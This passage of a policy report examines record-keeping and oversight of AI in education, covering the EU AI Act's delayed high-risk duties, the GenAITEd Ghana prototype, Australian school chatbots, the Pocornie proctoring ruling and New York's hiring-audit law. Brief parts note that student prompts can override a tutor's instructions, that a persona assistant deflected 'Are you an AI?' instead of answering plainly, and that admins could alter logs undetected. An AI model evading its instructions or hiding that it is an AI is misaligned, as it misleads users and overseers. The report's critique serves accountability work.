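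A school could itself turn an AI tutor into a high-risk system. Suppose the supplier sells the tutor only for homework help, and the school starts using its conversation records to grade pupils. Under Article 25 of the 2024 Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. These include far more than keeping logs, and few schools could meet them.

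These examples are guidance and do not bind a court. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the high-risk class on 19 May 2026. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, describe the guidelines as "not strictly binding" but expect them to influence regulators.

If the tutor became high-risk, the school would have to review its deletion schedule. The text of an exchange from the last week of term would be deleted after about a month, well short of six months. The school might argue that the times, versions and passage numbers, which it keeps for two years, are the log that the Act requires, and that the text is extra. Article 12 does not rule this out, but without the text nobody could investigate a wrong grade. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that data protection law still applies to personal data processed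 under it, so the school could not simply keep everything indefinitely.

### The postponement to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the third annex, including all four educational uses. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

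The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards and guidance that companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Both affect logging, since a company that built its log in 2026 might have had to rebuild it once the standards appeared. The delay hurts students, because one who receives an AI-proposed mark in the spring of 2027 has no right under the Act to expect that a log exists.

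If a company has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A marking product that reaches its first customer in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2029 without an adequate log. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so pupils at state schools may benefit more than those at private ones.

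How long products keep the exemption will depend on what regulators count as a significant change in design. Suppliers of AI products often replace the underlying model, as the homework tutor's supplier did on 3 November. If that counts, few products will stay exempt for long. If it does not, a supplier could change almost everything that affects a pupil's mark and still have no duty under the Act to record it.

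## GenAITEd Ghana: a teaching assistant built to match the three frameworks

Developers can add logging to their systems before a law requires it. GenAITEd Ghana, a prototype chatbot for the colleges that train Ghana's schoolteachers, records which language model it used and which part of the national curriculum it drew on. Nyaaba and colleagues posted a paper about the chatbot on 31 December 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. They wanted to show how to build the OECD, UNESCO and African Union principles into a working system, a step they thought the three organisations had left out.

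The team modelled the prototype on a college. Students belong to a course, year and semester, and a lecturer leads each course. Lecturers can create AI assistants for their own courses and choose each assistant's subject, tone, ethical limits and voice. One assistant, "Mr. Nabang", imitates the manner of an art education teacher and shares a surname with one of the paper's authors.

### One question from login to log

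Suppose Amina, a student teacher in Tamale, has to give a practice lesson and wants to know how to introduce fractions to a Primary 4 class. In the design that Nyaaba and colleagues describe, her question goes through eight steps:

1. **Login.** Amina logs in through her college and receives a digital pass that carries her role, "student teacher". The other roles are teacher and administrator. Her role determines which pages and functions she can open.
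2. **Course and group.** She sees the courses for her college, year, semester and specialisation. Her lecturer has set up a group with its own AI assistant and sent her a passkey to join it. Up to five people can share a group.
3. **Clarification.** She types or speaks her question, and a speech recognition program turns speech into text. The assistant asks follow-up questions, perhaps about what the pupils already know, then summarises her request for her to confirm or correct.
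4. **Retrieval.** The software searches the curriculum approved by Ghana's National Council for Curriculum and Assessment. The team split this curriculum into records that give the subject, grade, topic, competency and "learning indicator", which describes what a pupil should be able to do.
5. **Prompt assembly.** The software combines Amina's request with the matching records, standing instructions on the assistant's role and limits, and local details such as Ghanaian names and proverbs.
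6. **Outside model.** It sends this prompt to another company's language model, normally OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It can also use Anthropic's Claude or models available through Groq and Hugging Face, depending on cost, speed and the length of the prompt.
7. **Answer.** Amina reads the answer with its curriculum reference, or listens to it in a synthetic voice.
8. **Log.** The software stores the conversation with the time and other details.

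The curriculum records describe what children should learn from the early grades to junior high school. They suit Amina's question about fractions, but a question about her own college course might have no matching record. *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* (2025) describes the lead author's earlier tool for student teachers, which included the four-year Bachelor of Education curriculum and handbooks for teaching practice.

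### What the lecturer can see

Amina's lecturer can open the group's conversations and participation figures in a panel called "My Students", and can also join groups that students have started. If the assistant told Amina that a quarter is bigger than a third, the lecturer could correct the mistake before Amina repeated it to a class of children.

She would have to notice it in time, because the assistant answers without waiting for her approval. That is reasonable for lesson planning, where waiting a day for an answer would make the assistant much less useful. People other than lecturers might also read the conversations, since the software logs all interactions for research and for improving the system, according to Nyaaba and colleagues. Students would need to know that.

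The team lists seven fields for each conversation:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Conversation ID | A unique number for the dialogue |
| User role | Teacher, student teacher or administrator |
| Input mode | Voice or text |
| Curriculum reference | The topic, sub-topic and learning indicator |
| Model used | The company and the version of its model |
| Latency | How long the response took |
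| Feedback rating | The user's satisfaction and view of the answer's accuracy |

The database also holds the text and audio, with timestamps. This log goes beyond England's product safety standards in one respect, because it includes the source of an answer and the model version. The lecturer could use these to compare the faulty answer with the official curriculum and find out which model produced it.

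The list has no field for what a lecturer did about a mistake or for the version of the standing instructions, although a change in those instructions could alter every answer. The ID number belongs to a whole dialogue, so if the software switched models halfway through, a single "model used" entry could not show which one wrote the disputed sentence. The team would need a separate entry for each answer.

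### What the team tested

The team tested the prototype by logging in as teachers and students, opening courses, creating assistants and groups, and holding conversations by text and voice.

| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| Worked | Curriculum retrieval, customised assistants, groups with passkeys, text and voice conversations |
| Partly worked | Cloning a teacher's voice, long-term conversation history |
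| Early prototype | Video generation |
| Planned but not tested | Generated images of teachers |

For voice cloning, a lecturer records two or three minutes of speech, and the software tries to reproduce her accent and rhythm. The standard synthetic voice worked, but Nyaaba and colleagues found cloning unreliable and thought it would need additional models.

The problem with conversation history matters more for accountability. The software kept the history of each session, but the team said retrieving conversations from several days was "not fully optimized". In June, Amina's lecturer might not be able to find what the assistant had told Amina in March.

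The average response took about 1.8 seconds, which the team considers fast enough for conversation even on a 3G mobile network. The team does not report the slowest responses or how many it measured, so some may have taken much longer. For example, nine replies of one second and one of nine seconds also average 1.8 seconds, but a student who waits nine seconds might think the assistant has stopped working.

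The team also writes that the software consistently matched questions to the right part of the curriculum, but they don't say how many questions they tested. The number matters because even if the software correctly matched all of 20 randomly chosen questions, its true failure rate could still be almost 14%.

### How the team matched policy to features

The team then compared its design with texts from the OECD, UNESCO and the African Union. The table below condenses the result, and the middle column is the team's own summary of what the frameworks expect:

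| Dimension | Policy expectations | Features of the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency and explainability** | Clear purpose, traceable data flows, defined roles for models | Separate routes in the code for different functions, interaction logs, tables of response times and model use, curriculum references |
| **Fairness and inclusion** | Equal access, less bias, inclusion of local languages | Speech in English, Twi, Dagbani and Ewe; prompts that reflect Ghanaian culture; offline storage for poor connections |
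| **Privacy and security** | Data minimisation, controlled access, secure storage | Secure login, access by role, encrypted voice data, optional local hosting |
| **Accountability and governance** | Clear ownership, auditability, alignment with policy | Control by the institution, audit logs, curriculum traceability, local oversight |
| **Human-centred teaching** | Teachers' agency, human oversight, learning grounded in local culture | Teacher dashboards, group tools, feedback views, voice interaction |

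**Transparency.** The curriculum reference is the most useful feature here because Amina can look it up. Separate routes in the code may help a programmer find a fault, but Amina learns nothing from them. In a sample conversation, someone asked the assistant, Mr. Nabang, "Are you an AI?" The team praises it for keeping its tone and returning to advice on teaching. A stricter standard would require it to always begin its answer with "yes", which matters more when developers have designed an assistant to sound like a familiar teacher.

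**Fairness.** The team planned to measure how often speech recognition gets words wrong, but it reports no figures for any language. It describes the speech models as adapted to Twi, Dagbani and Ewe, and elsewhere names OpenAI's Whisper v3. Without adaptation, the large version of Whisper v3 supports none of the three, according to Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026), in *WaxalNet*, a comparison of speech recognition in 19 African languages. (Twi is a form of Akan, the language they tested.)

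Adapting a model reduces errors, but many remain. The best model that Olufemi and colleagues trained still had a word error rate of 29% to 30% in each of the three languages, or about six errors in a 20-word question. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in LowResource Languages* (2025) reports a similar rate, 29%, for a small Whisper model trained on about 100 hours of Akan. The prototype could do better or worse, since Olufemi and colleagues tested their models on recordings of people describing pictures, not asking about lessons.

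If the software mistook Amina's "smaller" for "bigger", the assistant could answer the opposite question. Asking her to confirm a summary is a sensible safeguard, and the team could measure how many errors students catch with it. Offline storage is of limited help, because the software can display saved pages without a connection but needs one to get a new answer from an outside model.

**Privacy.** The features in this row control who can read the data. None clearly reduces how much the system collects, although data minimisation is the first expectation listed. The database stores both text and audio, with no stated date for deleting either. Testing used only synthetic or anonymised recordings, but a college with real students would have to decide when to delete their data.

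**Accountability.** No college had put the system into regular use, so control by the institution was still a plan. The team does not say who would have to act on a complaint. The row also cites the African Union, whose guiding principles do not cover traceability.

The dashboards and group tools could support human-centred teaching by giving a lecturer real influence. But she needs a history that spans sessions to see whether a student keeps making the same mistake, and that feature only partly worked.

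The designers did this comparison themselves and set no standard that a row could fail. They also included features that had not passed their own tests, such as encrypted voice data for the unreliable cloning tool. The table therefore shows that the team considered each principle and included something relevant to it, but not that the prototype complies.

Nyaaba and colleagues also word their conclusion in two different ways. In the summary on the paper's web page, they write that the system "effectively enacted" principles of responsible AI. In the paper's own abstract, they write that the system's features "addressed" the frameworks' main requirements. The abstract's wording fits the evidence better.

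### Feedback from five teacher educators

In the last part of the evaluation, five experienced teacher educators in Ghana answered a set of guided questions in writing. They included a former dean and a head of department, and their subjects included mathematics, early grade education, art and science.

It is unclear whether the experts used the prototype. Nyaaba and colleagues write in one part of the paper that the experts "interacted with the system", and in another that they reviewed a recorded demonstration. One lecturer's comment about producing teaching materials quickly could be based on either.

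The difference affects what the feedback can show. A lecturer who tries the assistant can check its answers on a topic she knows well, but if she watches a recording, she sees only the questions someone else chose. She can still judge whether the idea suits Ghanaian colleges. All five were enthusiastic about that, and they particularly liked the assistant's connection to the national curriculum.

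Their warnings were more specific. One feared a "loss of human judgment", because teachers also have to understand their pupils' emotional and social lives. Another expected some lecturers to configure their assistants badly, so that students would get wrong answers. This is a weakness of letting every lecturer create an assistant, and the prototype has no reported test that an assistant must pass before students can use it.

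The concern about relying too heavily on AI has some support. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) cites a randomised study in which students with an unrestricted chatbot did better in practice but worse in a later test without it. A version that guided students with questions kept the practice benefit without the later loss. GenAITEd Ghana also asks questions, but mainly to clarify what student teachers want. Nobody has tested whether this improves their own lesson planning, and no student teachers took part in the evaluation.

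### Are the design features enforceable?

Nyaaba and colleagues conclude that they turned ethical principles into "enforceable design features". A feature is enforceable in a useful sense if something stops a user or a model from breaking the rule, and if someone can check that it does. The prototype's main features differ in this respect:

| Feature | What makes it hold | What the team reports |
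|---|---|---|
| Roles and passkeys | Code that refuses access | Ordinary logins and groups worked |
| Curriculum and ethical limits | Mainly written instructions to the language model | Ordinary conversations went well |
| Logging | Code that writes to a database | Session records worked, long-term history partly |
| Teacher oversight | A lecturer who reads and responds | The tools exist, but no college has used them over time |

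The claim is strongest for roles and passkeys, because the software can refuse a request whatever the user types. Even for these, the team reports no attempt to get around them. A simple test would be to log in as Amina and try to open the conversations of a group she doesn't belong to.

It is weakest for limits on what the assistant discusses. A language model usually follows its instructions, but a student's prompts can sometimes override them. The team also mentions "guardrail firewalls" that enforce ethical limits, but doesn't describe their rules or report any test of them.

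Pisan describes a programming tutor, already in use, that has a stronger design. He found that instructions alone did not reliably stop a model from giving the answer to a frustrated student, so his system uses ordinary code to limit the help allowed in each turn, on an eight-level scale. A separate program removes solution code from the reply, and another model checks risky replies before the student sees them. The tutor met all four of its acceptance criteria.

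GenAITEd Ghana could use the same approach for its curriculum rule. Before showing an answer, the software could check that the answer's reference matches a real record in the curriculum database and block the answer if it doesn't. This would keep invented references from reaching users, though a valid reference would not prove that the answer was correct. The team could then send 100 questions designed to lead the assistant off the subject and count how many improper answers got through.

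The audit log needs similar protection. Administrators manage both the activity logs and the prompt database, and the team reports no hash chain, outside copy or other way to detect a changed entry. An administrator could therefore change a prompt and also alter the record of its effects. No outsider has reported auditing the system. The log makes the prototype partly auditable, but an auditor would have to trust that administrators had not altered it.

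### Dependence on foreign companies

Nyaaba and colleagues criticise two earlier Ghanaian tools for relying on foreign commercial platforms, and they present their own prototype as a step towards educational sovereignty. Yet the prototype normally sends prompts to OpenAI and can use ElevenLabs, an American company, to produce speech. A college could keep the website and database on its own computers, but Amina's question would still leave the college whenever an outside model answered it.

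This dependence soon became a practical problem for the prototype. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is retiring, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 Turbo, the prototype's main model. OpenAI gave notice on 22 April, and the shutdown date falls about nine months after the team revised its paper. OpenAI also plans to close its hosted whisper-1 speech service on 26 February 2027, although colleges can run the open-source version of Whisper themselves.

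The prototype can switch between companies, which protects it against a complete failure. But the test results can't be assumed to hold after a switch, because a new model may follow the instructions differently or know less about Ghanaian schools. OpenAI advises customers to compare the old and new models' outputs on typical requests before switching. A team with a fixed set of curriculum questions and a pass mark could do this in a few days, but Nyaaba and colleagues published neither.

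More of the system can run locally, at least for speech. Olufemi and colleagues found that their most accurate adapted model needed 10.5 gigabytes of memory and, on a single processor thread, ran four to five times slower than real time. A lighter model needed 3.2 gigabytes and ran about four times faster than real time, with only about three to four more errors per hundred words in Akan, Dagbani and Ewe. For a college with ordinary computers, the lighter model is probably the better choice.

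Running a local language model would take more work, because the college would need suitable computers, reliable electricity and someone to maintain them. The answers might also be worse. Keeping conversations in Ghana could justify these drawbacks, but the college should first compare the models on its own questions. The college could also send less abroad by removing students' names and personal remarks from prompts.

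### After the January paper

The prototype shows that a small team can connect a national curriculum, a language model and a lecturer's dashboard using mostly existing software, and can record the model version and curriculum reference without waiting for a large company or a new law. This is evidence that general principles can influence a design. But the team went almost directly from principles to controls, without writing requirements that the controls could fail to meet.

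There is no sign that a college had adopted the system by early December 2026. *GenAITEd Ghana as a Context-Aware and Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI Agent*, another version of the paper, reports the same findings in its abstract. Nyaaba (2026) still called the system a prototype on 9 September 2026, in *Building Responsible AI Capacity in African Education*. He described it as linked to the national teacher education curriculum, so the team may have added college courses since January, or he may have used the term loosely.

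Nyaaba directs GenAI-ERA, a network that trains African educators and researchers to use AI. It supports student AI clubs in three Ghanaian colleges, but he writes that it has limited funding and depends heavily on volunteers. National policy may not help much. In *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI*, Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026) examined the AI strategy that Ghana launched in April 2026. They found an ambitious plan to train more than a million young people by 2033, but little attention to colleges of education. Several of them also worked on the prototype, so they have an interest in those colleges getting more support.

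Ghana's senior high schools have gone much further. In October 2025, the education ministry introduced AI apps for individual subjects in all 712 of them, using the PlayLab platform. Graphic Online's *Ghana, AI*, an opinion article by an investor in educational technology, cites an outside study that found 77% adoption, but the investor points out that figures for use do not show whether pupils are learning more. The apps rely on foreign companies, including Amazon and Anthropic for subsidised computing.

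Ghana News Agency's *Ghana Charts a Bold Path for Ethical AI in Education* (2025) reports that each of these apps needed at least 80% accuracy across 20 consecutive tests before curriculum writers and teachers reviewed it. If each test was a single question, an app could pass with 16 correct answers, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. This is a weak standard for a tool that thousands of teachers use, but it is more informative than a table of matching features because an app can fail it.

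A better test of GenAITEd Ghana would take little effort. Twenty members of the student clubs could each ask ten questions, some of them aloud in Twi, Dagbani or Ewe. Two lecturers could split the 200 answers and check each against the curriculum, which would take them five hours each at three minutes an answer. A month later, they could try to retrieve the same 200 conversations to see whether the conversation history had improved.

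## Who reads the records, and what follows

Someone would have to correct any faults that the two lecturers found in that test. People can be held accountable through a log only if someone reads it and can act on it. In education, that person may be a teacher, an official, a member of a complaints body or an outside auditor.

### Two Australian school assistants

New South Wales and South Australia run their own AI assistants for state schools. iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October* reported that NSWEduChat would open on 14 October 2025 to all public school students from Year 5, when most are about ten. South Australia planned to start extending its assistant, EdChat, to all public high schools on 13 October.

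The New South Wales education department keeps every question and answer, along with the pupil's name or an identifier. The NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice* describes who may see them:

| Reader | What they may see | Do they know who the pupil is? |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Conversations, for safety, quality and training | Yes |
| School staff | Alerts when a filter detects signs of self-harm | Yes |
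| Staff who prepare the data | Full records, which they may combine with other data the department holds | Yes |
| Analysts | Questions and answers without names, and overall patterns | No |

Under this notice, teachers may be able to read conversations but nobody is required to, so a school could hold a year of exchanges that no adult has opened. Some of them will be personal, because the NSW Department of Education's *Student use of NSWEduChat* tells families that pupils can enter names and addresses. It also says pupils should leave out sensitive information such as health records, but a ten-year-old may not be able to tell which information is sensitive.

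The department describes its trial in 50 schools as rigorous and reports praise from principals, but gives no error rate. South Australia has published more. It commissioned an outside review of EdChat's first year, which focused on uptake and usage, according to the South Australia Department for Education's *EdChat*. Everingham's *AI-driven EdChat goes statewide in SA schools* reports that more than 40% of students and 36% of educators used the assistant at least once.

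The review's best-known result is that 94% of students' interactions concerned curriculum subjects. The South Australia Department for Education (2024) explains the method in an appendix. The data covered 9,766 students at 16 schools and about 90,000 student interactions, too many to read. Analysts labelled 100 student and 100 educator interactions by hand, then had a language model summarise and categorise every interaction. They checked about 500 results themselves. They accepted "a lower accuracy level" because pupils' wording was ambiguous, and called the statistics indicative only.

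The 94% is hard to interpret because the keywords for health and physical education included mental health, drugs and alcohol, and personal safety. A pupil who asked for help with her own drinking could therefore have counted as doing schoolwork. The analysts also sorted interactions by subject, so a history question counted as history even if EdChat gave a wrong date. The review is good evidence that pupils used EdChat mostly for school subjects, but it doesn't show how often EdChat misled them.

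### Reading one exchange in a hundred

Suppose the school with the homework tutor has 24,000 exchanges in a busy week, and one in 1,000 contains a serious fault, or about 24 in all. A teacher reads 240 exchanges chosen at random. By the same calculation as in the retrieval test, the chance that all 240 are sound is 0.999 to the power 240, or about 79%, so she has about a 21% chance of seeing a serious fault.

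At two minutes an exchange, this takes her eight hours. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 24 faults, she would have to read about 2,800 exchanges, which would take 94 hours. These figures assume that she recognises every fault she reads. If she notices only half of them, her chance with 240 exchanges falls to about 11%.

If she reads 240 exchanges every week for ten weeks, her chance of seeing at least one fault rises to 91%, but by then pupils will have received about 240 faulty answers. A small random sample is suitable for finding common problems, such as references that don't support the answer, but it is a poor way to catch rare ones quickly.

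Pupils could help by reporting answers that look wrong, and a report costs the school almost nothing. But pupils will miss many errors. Syed cites 2025 research in which students overestimated their ability to detect AI errors and checked too little.

### What automatic alerts find and miss

Schools add automatic alerts because software can scan every exchange. *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days*, by Securly, an American company that sells monitoring software to schools, covers 1,300 school districts. The total averages 15,000 conversations a day. Reading them at one minute each would take more than 30 people working eight-hour days.

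Alerts also appeal to schools because they save teachers' time. Microsoft, which helped to build EdChat, promotes its filters as a way for teachers to concentrate on education instead of overseeing content. But the filters look for certain kinds of harm, so they would not catch the tutor's false statement that water shrinks when it freezes.

They can also miss the harms they are meant to find. A pupil may mention in passing that there is never any food at home, in words that the software does not associate with neglect. A filter sensitive enough to catch such remarks will raise more false alarms. Suppose 12 of the week's 24,000 exchanges contain signs of distress, and the filter detects ten of them but also flags 0.5% of the rest. The school would receive about 130 alerts that week, about 120 of them false, and by the third week the member of staff who receives them may be closing them unread.

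Someone also has to be at work when the alert arrives. By default, alerts in South Australia go to the principal, who can delegate them to another staff member, such as a wellbeing leader. Students can use EdChat in the evening, but the department does not monitor it in real time, and the school may not hear of an alert until the next school day. The department says EdChat is not a wellbeing service, but a student who writes to it in distress on a Friday night may not know that the school might not see her message until Monday.

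Other faults do not show up in what pupils write. The 5Rights Foundation's *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers*, based on research with the London School of Economics, reported that chatbots had given British pupils American helpline numbers. A filter that scanned only pupils' questions would miss this, but a teacher who read the replies could notice it. The porn site trackers would not appear in a conversation log, so the researchers had to examine the apps themselves.

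### Robin Pocornie's complaint

People read records more closely when someone complains. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took exams at home in 2020–21. The university used Proctorio, a program that monitors candidates through their webcams and checks that a face is present. Pocornie repeatedly received messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and had to log in again during an exam. She said the software recognised her reliably only when she shone a lamp on her face.

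VU denied that the software discriminated, so she went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that rules on discrimination complaints. Its rulings are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages, as Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) explains.

The Institute published an interim ruling on 9 December 2022. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reproduces the Institute's summary of its reasoning. Pocornie could not effectively examine the software, and European case law allows a person in that position to rely on more general evidence. Research had found that face detection generally works worse on people with darker skin, and both sides agreed that she had experienced problems. Together, these facts created a presumption of discrimination,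 which VU then had ten weeks to disprove.

VU had already offered two pieces of evidence. One was a study that Proctorio had commissioned from an outside party, but neither the Institute nor Pocornie could see it. The other was VU's own log data. VU said the data showed that Pocornie had not had exceptional difficulty logging in or an unusual number of restarts. The Institute found the data incomplete, partly because VU had not sufficiently compared her with other students.

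The university submitted a fuller analysis, and on 17 October 2023 the Institute ruled that the software had not discriminated against her. The Institute found that she "did not experience more problems during her exams than other students", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023). It attributed a slow identity check and a restart to other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses.

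The log data were central to both rulings. They did not help VU in 2022 but helped to clear it in 2023, mainly because of the comparison with other students. VU could make that comparison only because it still had login records from exams up to two years earlier. If it had deleted them, it would have struggled to rebut the presumption and would probably have lost. Shifting the burden of proof this way protects students when an organisation keeps poor records.

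However, the comparison could not show whether the software was slower for dark-skinned students as a group. For example, identity checks might take most students between 10 and 90 seconds, with an average of 30, but take dark-skinned students 45 seconds on average. A dark-skinned student who needed 60 seconds would still be well within the normal range. Finding the pattern requires comparing groups, and login records do not normally include skin colour. An exam that Pocornie took with a lamp in her face would also look much like any other successful login in the log.

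The Institute acknowledged part of this limit, stating that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) criticises the Institute for looking at Pocornie's case in isolation and notes that a VU professor wrote the statistical analysis. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, was not neutral either, since it had reviewed that analysis at the request of the organisation supporting Pocornie. But both sides could at least argue about the professor's report, whereas no outsider could test the study Proctorio commissioned.

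The broadcaster RTL ran its own test shortly before the final ruling and found that Proctorio detected Black faces significantly less well, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023). Three academics supported the conclusion. Proctorio objected that none of the test photographs came from a webcam, so the results did not represent a real exam. The objection is fair, but the company weakened its position by refusing to share its own study with RTL. A test with webcams, ordinary rooms and volunteers of different skin colours could have settled much of the dispute.

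In another Dutch education case, the group evidence did exist. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) concerns DUO, the agency that pays student grants. DUO's checks on students disproportionately disadvantaged those with a non-European migration background, which is indirect discrimination under European law even if the rule behind the checks looks neutral. For organisations that hold no data on ethnicity, the paper tests a tool that searches for clusters of people whom an algorithm treats differently. An exam office might use such a tool to decide where to look, though a person would still have to find out what the people in a cluster had in common.

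Pocornie did win on one point. VU took seven months to deal with her complaint, which the Institute treated as discrimination, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reports that the student ombudsman had not taken up her case or referred her to the right office, so she had to approach several bodies. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure and its use of remote exams.

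That response suggests that a ruling can matter without being binding. In a letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the government reported that, according to an evaluation of the Institute, more than three quarters of its findings of discrimination led to measures. But Pocornie had taken the exams in question more than two years before the final ruling, and the Institute had no power to compensate her.

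### New York's law on hiring tools

Pocornie had to start the inquiry herself, but New York City has tried to make inspection routine for hiring and promotion software. Under its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to help make these decisions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

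The law requires auditors to calculate an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 50 of 200 men (25%) and 30 of 200 women (15%), the impact ratio for women is 15 divided by 25, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that it creates no duty to act when an audit finds a disparity. An employer could therefore publish the ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

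Compliance is also hard to check. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software falls under it. An employer that publishes nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance".

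The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did little to resolve it. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). His December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026) and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its compliance reviews.

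Among 32 companies, state auditors found 17 possible breaches that the city had missed, while the city had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for businesses. DiNapoli's summary, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, leaving the city no records to check. The state later found room for improvement in how the city governs its own AI. The city relies on agencies to report what they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

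Hiring differs from education, but the same problem would arise in schools. If a ministry required audits only from schools that considered their AI important enough, it could not tell why the others had submitted none. Because the ministry already knows which schools exist, it could solve this by requiring every school to list its AI systems once a year or state that it has none. Failing to reply would then be a breach in itself, and inspectors could visit a random sample of schools that reported having no AI systems.

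The impact ratio could also be used in education, with some changes. A university could calculate one for an admissions tool the same way an employer does. For the homework tutor, it would be useful to compare how often different groups of pupils receive wrong answers. One school may have only six pupils who speak a particular language at home, too few for a meaningful percentage, so several schools would have to pool their results.

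### Terms for a useful audit

New York left much of the method to its auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the software, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The rules also leave open whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole decision, including the people who use it. RTL and Proctorio disagreed on a similar point, whether photographs were enough or a test had to reproduce a real exam.

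A university that uses AI to propose essay marks could settle these questions in its contract before a dispute arises:

| Condition | Possible contract term |
|---|---|
| **Access** | The auditor may read the complete log and submit 500 test essays |
| **Independence** | The university's governing body chooses the auditor and pays the fee |
| **Stated criteria** | The system fails if its average mark for any group of 50 or more students differs from the examiners' by more than one mark |
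| **Deadline for repair** | The supplier corrects the fault within 20 working days, or the university suspends the system |
| **Remedy** | An examiner re-marks every affected essay before the university awards degrees |

Access may be the hardest term to obtain, since a supplier may want to protect its software. The auditor can reduce this problem by submitting test essays and measuring the results, which doesn't require seeing how the software works. Suppliers' own disclosures are a weak substitute. Syed observes that the reports AI developers publish about their models lack the detail an institution would need to verify them, and he wants independent certification like that common in medicine and aviation.

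Auditors can be more or less independent. An auditor hired by the supplier has a reason to please it, and a university that has spent a large sum on a system may not want to learn that it fails. An examiner from another university would have less at stake. Publishing an audit's method and figures also helps, because critics can then find mistakes even when the auditor has an interest in the result.

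Universities most easily overlook the remedy, because an audit usually examines the system rather than the people affected. Suppose the auditor in the contract above finds in July that the software gave 80 students two marks too few. Correcting the software helps next year's students, but these 80 still need someone to re-mark their essays and tell them the result. Any who missed a place on another course because of those marks may need more. A university should decide in advance who will contact affected students, since most will not know anything went wrong.

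A small college could not afford a full audit of every tool, but it could reserve outside audits for systems that affect marks or admission and have its own staff review the rest.

### The surveillance objection

A record that helps settle a complaint also shows what someone did. A school that logs pupils' questions, scans them for danger and lets teachers read them is watching its pupils, whatever its reasons. *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* (2025), a presentation on exam software by BCcampus, which supports colleges in British Columbia, says that such monitoring sends students the message "You are not trusted." It adds that a classroom without mutual trust is not a good place to be.

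The Pocornie case strongly supports this objection. Proctoring programs can take video, listen through the microphone, record keystrokes and view a student's browsing history. VU's decision to monitor its students produced both the problem that led to the complaint and the login data that cleared the university, and neither would have arisen if the exam had been held in a hall.

Records collected for one purpose also tend to be used for others. In New South Wales, staff may combine pupils' conversations with other data the department holds before removing the names. The department aims to improve public education, and pupils do not have to use the assistant. But a pupil whose teacher builds lessons around it may not feel free to refuse, and her parents consented when she enrolled, as part of a general agreement on online services.

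Teachers also have reason to worry. A log showing that a teacher approved the software's marks for 120 essays in four minutes is useful evidence that human oversight has failed. But a head teacher could use the same log to rank teachers by speed or to question one who often overrules the software. Teachers who expect this may accept marks they disagree with, which would weaken the oversight the log was meant to prove.

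Reading fewer children's conversations and testing the tutor more is better than keeping no records, because a pupil given a wrong mark would need records to support her complaint. Staff can test the tutor without reading a child's words by writing questions with known answers, such as "Does water expand when it freezes?", and having a program submit them from a test account. If one answer in 1,000 is faulty and the test questions resemble pupils' own, submitting 3,000 test questions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

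Test questions won't cover everything pupils ask, so the school would still need to read real conversations when someone disputes an answer, and perhaps a small sample with names removed. Safety alerts are harder to reconcile with privacy because the software has to scan every message. A school might reasonably accept this scanning for a chatbot that answers anything a 12-year-old types, but reject it for a spelling game that accepts only single words.

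The school can also ask whether it needs the system at all. VU promised to reconsider whether it could hold remote exams responsibly, but pointed out that some students cannot come to campus. These students may be unable to take an exam that is only held there.
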